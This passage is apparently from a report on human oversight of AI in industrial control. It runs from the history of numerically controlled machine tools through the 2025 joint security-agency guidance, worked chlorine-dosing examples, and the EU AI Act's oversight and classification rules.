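Noble conceded the main technical point, that neither a machinist nor a recording could produce the parts the Air Force wanted. Those parts required a machine to move along four or five axes at once, often in difficult metals, and machinists could not make such movements for a recording to replay. Numerical control also promised larger savings on the templates and special holders that factories had to make and store.

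GE's recording system had faults of its own. The motors that followed the machinist's movements introduced small errors, and the replay added more. The team had trouble stopping and restarting a recording, and could not yet replay a slow recording at a higher speed. It demonstrated the system on a lathe that moved in only two dimensions. Some visitors thought the equipment, which had about 200 electronic tubes, was too complicated for a workshop. Lowell Holmes, who led the project, blamed its failure partly on the lack of a finished product to show.

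More money might have fixed these faults. The Air Force was paying MIT to solve equally serious problems with numerical control, so the two methods never had an equal chance to improve. But equal funding would not have removed the limit on shape, and the falling price of computing would have helped programming more than recording. Record-playback might have survived for another ten or twenty years on simple parts, but it seems unlikely to have remained the main method.

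The British experience supports Noble on the importance of a buyer. Hamilton (1997) found that four projects to develop numerical control began there in the mid-1950s, three at electronics firms and one at a machine-tool maker. The companies abandoned all four after the expected market did not appear. The comparison is loose, since Britain and the United States differed in much more than military purchasing.

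The evidence on managers' motives is harder to judge. Noble interviewed many of the engineers some thirty years after the events, and an engineer who wanted to sell a machine had good reason to tell managers that it would give them control. Saving money and controlling workers are also hard to separate, because a manager who stops workers from pacing their output gets more parts from the same machine. Noble replied that calling everything cost-cutting hides the conflict that underlies the costs. That is a fair answer, but it means that a company's accounts could not show which motive was stronger.

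Other historians disagreed about how much of Noble's argument to accept. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, describes the reception of *Forces of Production* as "distinctly polarized". Carroll Pursell expected it to become a classic. David Brody, a labour historian who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, found the approach dogmatic and saw a gap between what the military wanted and what companies wanted. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but objected that Noble had neglected economic explanations of innovation.

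### Who programmed the machines

Numerically controlled machines still required skill on the shop floor, even if managers chose them to remove it. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so somebody had to watch the cut and correct it. Noble found that many companies first put unskilled people on the new machines and soon changed their minds.

Operators also kept some control over the pace. The machines had a dial that slowed the programmed cutting speed, and in some workshops Noble found every dial set at 70 or 80%. Managers responded by programming the machines at 130% of the intended rate, so a machine with its dial at 70% would run at 91% of that rate. Some managers locked the dials, but then operators could not make the adjustments that good parts required.

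Operators using the same types of machine could have very different authority. In 1978 Noble visited a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, and compared it with GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts. Both had about the same number of employees, made similar products, including aircraft parts, and used the same types of computer-controlled machine. At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could edit a program, and the controls were often locked. If a program failed during the evening or night shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning.

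Kongsberg's operators were trained in programming and routinely edited the programs. They could change the order of operations or restructure the whole program. When they were satisfied, they produced a corrected tape, which a programmer approved before it went into the library. Programmers still wrote most of the programs for highly complex aircraft parts. One programmer told Noble that he did not mind the changes, because the operator had to make the part and usually knew the machine best.

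Noble attributed the difference largely to the union. In 1971 Norway's metalworkers had hired the national computing centre to study the new technology, and they later won the right to take part in decisions about it. At Kongsberg they had a "data shop steward", who examined each planned system for features that could monitor individual workers. A second person checked that the steward did not lose touch with workers on the shop floor.

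This is good evidence that the machines did not determine who could edit a program, but it is weak evidence about which arrangement worked better, because Noble gave no comparable figures for output or scrap and openly sympathised with the Norwegians. He also chose an unusual factory, as he acknowledged.

American practice also varied. In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), Maryellen Kelley asked how workplaces that let blue-collar workers program their machines differed from those that did not. This variation means that the technology alone did not determine who programmed the machines. Kelley also moved beyond Noble's question of whether a technology destroys workers' skills by looking for the conditions under which those skills grow.

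Company size may have been one such condition. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books in December 1984, B. Kuttner, who ran a business in computer systems for toolmaking, wrote that small workshops had embraced numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. He had never seen the change succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, who now also planned the cutting. He thought separating programming from cutting was typical of aerospace companies, which he said owned fewer than 10% of the machines.

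The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, disputed the numbers. In a 1983 survey by the magazine *American Machinist*, plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment and 60% of all machine tools, so smaller plants had the same share of the new equipment as of machine tools overall. Kuttner had overstated his case, but by then numerical control was no longer mainly a big company's technology. Fallows noted that prices had fallen and that the smallest workshops were increasing their share.

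Cheaper computing therefore favoured programming over recording, as Noble's critics would expect, but it did not favour programming in the office over programming on the shop floor. Once each machine had its own small computer, an operator could edit programs at the machine. Noble thought these machines suited operator control better than any earlier ones, and Kongsberg's operators used them that way.

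### Information for the operator

Recorded movements and cutting programs are both data, and a factory can give data to its workers as well as to its machines. Shoshana Zuboff built a theory on this in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), which Burton-Jones calls one of the most celebrated texts in information systems research (*What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*). A company can use computers to automate, replacing people's effort and judgement as older machinery did. But computers also turn each event in the plant into information, and Zuboff's word for this second effect is "informate". Managers then decide whether workers can see the information and act on it.

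Her research covered paper mills, a pharmaceutical company, a bank and other workplaces. In the pulp mills, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, operators who used to check the pulp by hand had to judge it from a screen. The work became cleaner and safer. Some operators had to depend on a computer they did not trust, while others came to rely on it completely. Nuclear regulators now worry about the same two reactions to AI.

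In the imaginary heated tank, an optimiser needs the batch schedule, the price of steam and the position of the steam valve. The owner could send this information only to the optimiser, which then changes the setpoint, or could also show the operator what each degree costs per hour. The second arrangement works with any level of autonomy. Operators can learn from an optimiser in direct control if they see the costs and the valve position, but they learn very little from an advisory one that shows only a recommended number. Zuboff's distinction therefore covers whether people understand the plant better or worse after the software is installed, which the scales of autonomy leave out.

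### Three positions

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own path and that workplaces have to adapt to it. Applied to industrial AI, it implies that direct control will spread to every plant once the software is good enough. Noble took the opposing view, that technology offers a range of possibilities and people with power choose among them according to their interests. On a third view, people do choose, but their early choices limit later ones as companies buy equipment, train staff and agree on standards.

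The machine tools support each view on a different point. Determinism best explains the machining of the parts themselves, because a five-axis wing section required calculation whatever anyone wanted. It doesn't explain well who edits the program, as Lynn and Kongsberg show. APT is the clearest case of a choice hardening into a constraint. The Air Force chose it for its own reasons, and a small workshop that wanted military contracts then had to accept it. Cheap computers later reopened part of the question, so a hardened choice need not be permanent.

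As with automatic machine tools, technical requirements limit some of the owner's choices about AI control but leave others open. A person can't approve every movement of a valve that needs adjusting each second, but the owner can still decide whether the operator may change the AI's limits, see its reasons or switch it off without asking permission.

### Capability and permission

Two recent papers apply the argument about design choice to AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. By this definition, a simple agent that runs unattended has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult someone before each action.

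Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role. An *operator* plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over its part at any time. A *consultant* gives preferences and expertise when asked by the agent, which now leads the work. An *approver* is needed mainly for consequential steps, and an *observer* only watches, with an emergency stop. Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one office agent that keeps the same model, tools and task, to show that the developer can change the level without changing the agent's capability.

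The tank's optimiser could be set to any of the five levels. But the scheme comes from office work, and at the consultant level the user may only be able to send the agent requests, not take control directly. That is tolerable when the agent is writing a report, but a plant operator needs a way to take over at every level.

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), is about a decision made by a system's owner, not its developer. It gives each system two grades. The first, from C1 to C5, describes what the system can do, from recognising patterns to running a whole operation. The second, from A1 to A5, describes what the company allows it to do, from single tasks on request to decisions under a general policy. The capability grade sets the highest permission level that reviewers may consider. If the risk at that level is too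 high, they lower the level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil has applied the scheme to two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue that goal by itself (C4), but a person supervises it (A3) because a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of A3 but only gives advice (A2), because its answers are hard to verify independently and installing the wrong equipment at the bottom of a well is hard to undo.

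These reasons, reversibility and the ability to check, also distinguish a cooling system from a petrol tank. The two examples show that a large company sometimes lets software do less than it technically could. They are weaker evidence that the scheme makes operations safer, since employees describe their own company's practice and report no accident or error rates.

The scheme also fits some industrial controllers poorly. Zheng and colleagues cite commands to a chemical process as an example of irreversible actions. Some of these commands are irreversible, but an operator can usually undo a small change in a steam valve within minutes. Systems also get higher capability grades for planning and using tools, which the controller at Yokkaichi does not need. It would probably rank near the bottom, at C1 or C2, and so be limited to giving advice, although it has moved two valves by itself for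 years. The text allows a less capable system more freedom within a narrow scope, but the table of maximum levels does not include this exception. For plant control, a narrow and well-tested ability may justify more authority than a broad one.

Noble would have asked who sits on the review. Zheng and colleagues mention AI researchers, engineers, lawyers and specialists in risk and governance. They do not mention the operators who will work with the system, whereas Kongsberg's union had a representative to speak for them. Operators know about faults that the drawings don't show, so excluding them from the review is a practical weakness as well as a political one.

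### Pressure on the owner

Competition can make it expensive for an owner to refuse direct AI control, even if the owner is formally free to do so. Suppose steam accounts for 20% of a plant's costs, and an AI saves 6% of the steam by giving advice and 8% in direct control. The extra 2% of steam is worth only 0.4% of total costs, but if the plant's profit equals 2% of its costs, that saving equals a fifth of its current profit. A rival that accepts the risk of direct control could then undercut an owner who refuses it. This pressure depends on how much more direct control saves than advice, not on the total saving from AI, and the companies using AI in chemical plants have not measured that difference. Owners may therefore feel more pressure than the evidence justifies.

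The aircraft companies adopted APT because their largest customer wanted it, not because it had beaten their own languages in the market. An insurer, a parent company or a big customer could likewise push a plant towards more AI or less.

Owners also cite staff shortages, a reason Noble distrusted. He argued that companies create shortages by cutting apprenticeships and paying too little, then buy machines to fill the gap. This objection is strong over ten years, because an owner has time to train people. It is much weaker if three of a plant's ten operators will retire within two years and a replacement needs five years to become fully skilled. Giving AI direct control can then keep the plant running, but it also reduces the practice through which new operators would learn, so a temporary shortage can become permanent unless training continues.

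Suppliers may limit the owner's choice most, because they make part of it before the owner is involved. GE sold its controls only to machine-tool builders, who had little interest in record-playback because it made their existing designs obsolete. Harry Palmer, a manager on the project, believed the factories using the machines would have wanted record-playback but never heard of it. For the same reason, calling autonomy a design decision does not help an owner whose supplier has already made that decision by building an AI function into the next version of the control system.

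Some suppliers, such as Imubit, let the owner choose how much authority the AI has. If a supplier does not, the owner needs to be able to switch off AI features, which the joint guidance of December 2025 addresses. The owner also needs something to switch back to. If the new version no longer includes the conventional controller, or the plant has removed its manual controls and let its operators' skills lapse, the owner cannot in practice switch off the AI, even if the switch works.

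## The joint guidance of nine security agencies, December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Owners who want the means to switch AI off can cite this guidance when they negotiate with suppliers.

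CISA and ASD's ACSC describe every action in the guidance as voluntary. They wrote it for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks, with help from the oil company BP, five suppliers of network and security products, and some unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations. The named contributors include none of the big suppliers of control systems, which may be why the advice is more specific about networks than about control.

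The agencies organise their advice under four principles:

1. Understand the risks of AI and train staff to deal with them.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and what it will mean for data, suppliers and existing equipment.
3. Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

Under the second principle, the agencies tell owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job. They illustrate this with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, reduce downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. Setting such targets in advance makes it harder to claim success later if the AI misses them. But in both of the guidance's worked examples, the AI predicts maintenance needs and doesn't control anything.

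The table of AI uses by Purdue level is similarly cautious, since it places language models on the business networks. Honeywell has already gone further by using them to warn control room operators, which the table does not rule out because it only lists examples.

### How much control the agencies would allow

The main recommendation on authority, one line in a long list, is that owners should "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and latency. The agencies do not say how much active control is acceptable. They must accept some, because their table includes small models that balance loads inside local controllers, where nobody could approve each action. In its press release, NSA (2025) makes a narrower recommendation, a human in the loop for "critical decisions", but the guidance does not define which decisions are critical.

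Latency is an odd reason to add a person. An AI may well be too slow for a fast control loop, but waiting for a person's approval would add more delay. Latency is a better reason to keep slow AI out of fast loops altogether.

The agencies are firmer about language models, which can invent plausible but false information. They write that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", but do not make clear which other kinds of AI they mean. The guidance would still allow a language model to recommend a setpoint, or to change one that does not affect safety.

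The agencies recommend that any process using AI have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should set thresholds in advance for switching to the fallback, for example when the AI's performance drops below a required level. The agencies also want an inventory of the AI components and everything that relies on them, since switching off one model may disable equipment nobody thought of as AI.

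People remain responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use. The agencies let each owner decide who is responsible, and advise settling the roles of developers, suppliers and users before an incident. They also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

### Sending data out of the plant

The agencies prefer "push-based" designs, in which a program inside the plant sends readings to a server outside the control network. The AI works from that server and has no standing access to the plant. If the transfer is one-way, the equipment in between can carry data only outwards, for instance because it has a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. An intruder who takes over the AI can then read the data but cannot send a command back. The readings still need protection, because attackers can use them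 to plan a more damaging attack.

This design works for an AI that only gives advice, but not for one that controls equipment from outside the plant, as Google's cooling system does. As a compromise, a program inside the plant could fetch a new setpoint from the outside server every few minutes and check it against fixed limits. The plant would open every connection itself, so nobody outside would have standing access. But an intruder who altered the setpoint on the server could still move the process anywhere within the limits, so the limits would matter more than which side opened the connection. Running the AI inside the plant avoids the need to regularly fetch setpoints from outside.

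A companion document, NCSC-NZ's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026), followed in January. Its eight principles are goals rather than minimum requirements. Rockwell Automation, which supplies control equipment, summarises one of them as making all traffic outbound-only and opening access only when someone needs it. That works for an engineer who connects twice a year for repairs, but hardly for an AI that sends a setpoint every few minutes.

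### What to demand from suppliers

Some control equipment now comes with AI built in, and it may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise owners to negotiate contracts that cover:

- what the AI features do, which software components they contain and where the supplier hosts the models;
- notice from the supplier if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
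- whether the supplier may train its AI on the plant's data;
- whether the product can run on site without constant access to the internet;
- the conditions for switching AI features on and off, with the operator in control.

In the last item, "operator" probably means the company that runs the plant, as it does in most of the guidance. A contract could therefore satisfy the agencies even if it left control of the switch with a head office. The person on the night shift would then have to telephone for permission, as some staff did at Yokkaichi. The owner should specify who may use the switch and require the rest of the equipment to keep working after it is used. A small owner may not have the bargaining power to get these terms.

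### Chlorine dosing with AI as an adviser

An imaginary waterworks shows how far the guidance can take an owner. A pump adds chlorine to river water, which then spends half an hour in a tank while the chlorine kills germs. An analyser at the tank's outlet measures the residual, the chlorine that is left. In simplified form,

residual = dose − demand,

where demand is the amount that impurities use up. The works wants a residual of 0.8 milligrams per litre (mg/l). Demand is normally 1.2 mg/l, so a dose of 2.0 is right. After heavy rain, demand can rise to 1.8, and the same dose leaves only 0.2, too little to keep the water safe on its way to the town.

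The existing controller holds the dose at 2.0 mg/l as the flow changes, and an operator raises it by hand after rain. The company is considering a learned model that predicts demand from the river's cloudiness, its temperature and the rainfall. At first, the model would only display a recommended dose.

Following the guidance, the company would first ask whether conventional equipment could do this. A controller that corrected the dose from the analyser's reading might be enough, although it would react half an hour late. If the company still preferred AI, it would test the model away from the live plant, send it data through an outward connection, and log its inputs and recommendations. The company would also train operators to check the advice by other means, such as testing a water sample by hand.

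The agencies suggest handling AI recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. That process suits a proposal to replace a pump, but an AI system that recommends a new dose every 15 minutes would generate 96 change requests a day. The company would have to approve a range of doses once and let operators accept recommendations within it.

The agencies also tell owners to compare false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose the model checks for dosing faults every hour, a real fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and the model detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal hours. In 10,000 hours, it would give 9.5 correct warnings and about 200 false ones, so only about one warning in 22 would be real.

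### Chlorine dosing with write access

The company next considers letting the AI set the dose. If an operator has to approve each change, this meets the agencies' recommendation for a human in the loop. But research on supervised automation suggests that an operator who approves 96 mostly sensible changes a day is likely to stop checking them. If nobody approves the changes, the company is doing what the agencies want to limit, and has to decide for itself whether this case is acceptable.

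Setting the dose is arguably a safety decision, since the agencies' examples of systems that can harm people include those that deliver chemical agents. A language model should therefore almost certainly not choose the dose. The agencies give no clear answer for a small predictive model. They warn only in general terms that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

For AI that changes control logic, the agencies suggest that a person step in at safety thresholds, on readings from alternative sensors, or when the plant's state changes. The waterworks could start with a threshold, limiting the pump to doses between 1.5 and 3.5 mg/l. In normal conditions, the worst overdose would then leave a residual of 2.3 mg/l, but after heavy rain a dose of 1.5 mg/l would leave no chlorine. Fixed limits would prevent a gross overdose but not a dangerous underdose, so the works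 also needs an analyser that the AI cannot influence.

The company needs to choose the fallback with similar care. When the residual leaves the range from 0.5 to 1.2 mg/l, the company could return control to the old controller or switch to a fixed dose of 2.8 mg/l, and either would satisfy the guidance. The old controller's dose of 2.0 mg/l is wrong in unusual weather, when the AI is most likely to fail, and would not protect the town in a storm. A dose of 2.8 mg/l would leave a residual of 1.6 mg/l in normal conditions and 1.0 mg/l after rain, which is safer until a person takes over.

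The guidance also does not say how fast a person must be able to respond. At normal flow, water with the wrong dose reaches the analyser after 30 minutes and the first customers 20 minutes later. An operator on site needs 15 minutes to confirm the reading and close the outlet valve, and so finishes after 45 minutes, with five to spare. The same operator fails in other conditions:

| Situation | Alarm sounds after | Valve closed after | Water reaches customers after |
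|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flow, operator on site | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Flow doubles in the morning, operator on site | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Normal flow at night, operator on call 40 minutes away | 30 minutes | 85 minutes | 50 minutes |

The agencies acknowledge that timing requirements vary between sectors but give no method for calculating them. The company would have to calculate the process safety time itself, for the worst flow and the worst staffing. It might then let the analyser close the valve automatically, without any AI, provided the town has enough stored water.

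The guidance also leaves the company to decide how long the AI should act as an adviser before it gets write access, how often operators should set the dose by hand to stay in practice, and who may return control to the AI after a failure.

### Four modes of oversight

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches authority to the task more explicitly, describing four modes of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure. The waterworks examples in the last column are illustrations.

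| Mode | Role of people | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | Low-risk tasks, and actions too fast for people | Adjusting the pump every second as the flow changes |
| Human-on-the-loop | Monitor and override | Steady operation and predictive maintenance | Setting the dose in normal weather |
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve before the system acts | Decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring a service | Setting the dose after heavy rain |
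| Human-in-command | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and large failures | Deciding whether to keep supplying water of doubtful quality |

Somebody also has to set the goals and limits in the other three modes, so the fourth is not simply one more step towards human control. Sharma and Pursiainen accept such overlaps and expect a system to switch between modes or use several at once.

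Their clearest case for full automation is work where people are physically too slow to act, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds or stopping an electrical failure from spreading. The agencies draw nearly the opposite conclusion from speed. They urge caution with AI in direct control because problems can develop faster than an operator can respond.

Both points are sound, but the fast action need not come from AI. On the heated tank, it came from a float switch. On a power grid, a fuse or a fixed-rule protection relay is also fast, and engineers can predict what it will do. The case for AI is strongest where no simple rule works, and even there conventional equipment should be able to limit the damage. Sharma and Pursiainen allow full automation only if the design and its safeguards assure functional safety. That condition is hard to meet, and the agencies warn that AI systems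 may not reach the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

The four modes give two answers for chlorine dosing. Dosing is steady operation, which suggests human-on-the-loop, but a wrong dose could harm people, which suggests human-in-the-loop. The waterworks could switch between them. In clear weather, the AI would set doses between 1.8 and 2.4 mg/l by itself, and once the river's cloudiness passed a fixed value, an operator would have to approve each change. This follows the agencies' suggestion to bring in a person when the plant's state changes. But the requests for approval would come during storms, when operators are busiest, so the works would need extra staff or a safe dose to hold while waiting for approval.

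Sharma and Pursiainen base their argument on earlier literature and did not test the modes on operators or equipment. Their water-sector examples are robots that inspect pipes, tunnels and dams, so applying the scheme to dosing extends it somewhat beyond those examples.

### Later guidance in 2026

The agencies' next joint document on AI, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), was stricter. ASD's ACSC wrote it with five partner agencies and published it in May. It recommends using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, increasing an agent's independence in stages, and withdrawing that independence after failures. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should not take high-impact actions without approval. At the waterworks, this would rule out a language-model agent that set the dose by itself or decided when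 the weather was bad enough to require consulting a person.

The May guidance mainly concerns office IT, and it refers readers to the December document for governance in industrial plants. It recommends stages but does not specify how long each should last or what error rate would justify moving to the next.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may provide more specific advice. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April that NIST would develop a profile, a tailored set of risk management practices, for AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is to cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system loses functions gradually instead of failing all at once. NIST also asked where practical guidance was lacking, and the waterworks' unanswered questions about response times and thresholds would be a good reply.

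The NSA's October 2026 advice on industrial networks recommends "zero trust", in which a network continuously verifies every user, device and message. This can establish that a command to set a dose came from the approved AI, but not that the dose is right. ExecutiveGov's article on the advice, *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, still cited the December 2025 document as the joint guidance on AI in plants.

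### Who follows it

There is little public evidence that organisations have adopted the guidance. The American Hospital Association recommended it to hospitals for systems such as energy control, ventilation and life safety (AHA, 2025). Xage, a security supplier, markets a product as a way to put the four principles into practice. These examples show that organisations have noticed the guidance, but not how many plants have changed what their AI is allowed to do.

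Evidence on manual fallback is discouraging. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The question was not specifically about AI. But if the waterworks' AI and its conventional controller both failed at six on a Friday evening and the supplier's engineer came at nine on Monday morning, the staff would have to dose by hand for 63 hours.

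Small utilities may also lack the staff to follow the advice. John Watters, head of the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a typical small water utility has one IT person, who looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. Even basic precautions are often missing. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, and that many of the affected devices had default passwords, had no password, or should never have been on the internet.

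A utility in that position is unlikely to maintain an AI inventory, test fallback thresholds and monitor a model for drift. It would do better to use the AI only for advice, with no connection back into the plant, or to buy a second chlorine analyser instead.

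## European law and the standards for functional safety

A waterworks in the European Union will soon have less freedom to settle such questions for itself. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. When industrial AI is classed as high-risk, it is usually because it is a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that term in July 2026. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them, whatever its purpose.

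The supplier has a lot of influence over the first test because the supplier states what the product is for. According to the Omnibus, software intended solely for optimisation, efficiency or automation has no safety function. The second test depends on what happens when the software goes wrong, so the supplier cannot avoid it through careful wording. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) applies the second test to AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. That AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a mistake would mean discomfort or a higher bill.

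### Infrastructure and regulated products

Such components can qualify as high-risk under the Act by two routes. The first covers the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants and oil fields are not on the list. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
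|---|---|---|
| Data centres and networks | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |
| Water | Sensing water pressure; predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Robots that patrol a plant and only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning operators of a likely outage |

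The draft guidelines do not class the pipeline program as high-risk, partly because separate safety systems keep working without it. They also exclude the outage warning, because it is one precaution among several and does not act by itself. They exclude a program that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, but it is hard to distinguish from the high-risk one in the table. Advisory mode does not guarantee an exemption. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the draft guidelines, reports that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

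None of the examples for water, gas, heating or electricity involves an AI that runs the process, so they don't settle the case of the imaginary waterworks whose AI sets the chlorine dose. A wrong dose could make people ill, which suggests that the AI is a safety component. But Recital 55, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles, describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that "are not necessary in order for the system to function", as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. A literal reading could exempt an AI that the works needs for normal dosing and cover one that only monitors the water pressure. A recital cannot override the definition in an article, so the waterworks would be unwise to rely on the recital.

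The second route covers products that already have EU safety rules, including lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. For example, a factory might add an AI optimiser to a gas-fired steam boiler, which counts as pressure equipment, to adjust the mixture of gas and air. Too little air can leave unburnt gas that later explodes. If nothing else prevents this, the optimiser is a safety component. If a separate device cuts off the gas whenever the air supply falls too low, a faulty optimiser would normally cause only a shutdown. The optimiser might then fall outside the high-risk class, because the European Commission wants the danger to be more than theoretical. The optimiser can count as a safety component even though the factory added it later, because the draft also covers updates, add-ons and remote services.

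This route's second condition is that the product must require a conformity assessment by an outside body. Some product laws let a manufacturer do the assessment itself if it follows official standards. Manufacturers can still do this, but it does not take the product out of the high-risk class, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

### What Article 14 requires

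Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. In the version published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, a supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
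- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

For the boiler, the first item might mean telling operators that the developers never trained the optimiser on gas mixed with hydrogen. For the last item, the ordinary controller has to take over the air valve, because a frozen valve could make the fuel-air mixture dangerous as soon as the load changed.

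Nothing on the list requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The legislators could therefore have required approval in industrial plants too, but did not. Sharma and Pursiainen also conclude that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. An optimiser at Level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale does the whole job and reports what it did. It could comply if someone can monitor and stop it.

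Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use, so the supplier has to provide more as autonomy increases. The article gives no response times, but the word "effectively" should rule out oversight that is too slow to prevent harm. If a boiler can reach a dangerous mixture in ten seconds and an operator needs a minute to understand the display, a stop button gives no effective protection against that fault. The supplier would need limits that the AI cannot override, which Sharma and Pursiainen include among the Act's oversight measures.

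### Oversight on paper

Critics fear that companies will comply by naming a supervisor and changing nothing else. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a complaint that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says teams asked for proof of oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

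The duty to remain aware of over-reliance seems especially easy to satisfy on paper, since a supplier could add a warning to the manual and still leave the operator with 300 recommendations a shift. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence that oversight works at all. The experiments on operators gave mixed results, so that claim is too strong, but it is a fair objection to treating oversight as proven protection.

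The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An organisational chart does not prove that staff have any of these, so an inspector could ask when the night operator last ran the boiler without the AI, and whether that operator has the authority to switch it off or would phone for permission, as some operators did at Yokkaichi.

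Article 26 also requires these organisations to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system. This requirement is much weaker than the arrangement at Kongsberg, where the union took part in decisions about new systems.

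On balance, the Act requires real oversight, but the critics are right to worry about its enforcement. The Act sets no minimum hours of practice and no maximum number of alerts per operator. Its effect will therefore depend largely on whether inspectors ask for records of drills and interventions or accept a job title as evidence of oversight.

### The dates after the Omnibus

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The duties had been due to apply from August 2026 for critical infrastructure and August 2027 for regulated products.

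| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety law |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for regulated products, and machinery must have equivalent AI requirements |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

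Many existing systems will be exempt for longer, because the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union explains that the exemption covers a type and model, so a supplier can continue to sell new units of an unchanged system. A boiler optimiser first sold in June 2028 could reach new customers in 2031 without meeting the high-risk duties. The exemption is harder to justify for software that retrains every day, as the agent in Trane's buildings did, than for a steel part, whose behaviour does not change after it leaves the factory. The Omnibus does not specify when retraining counts as a significant change of design.

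The rules for products may also become lighter before they apply, so a supplier of boiler software cannot yet know its exact duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not also apply.

### Machinery

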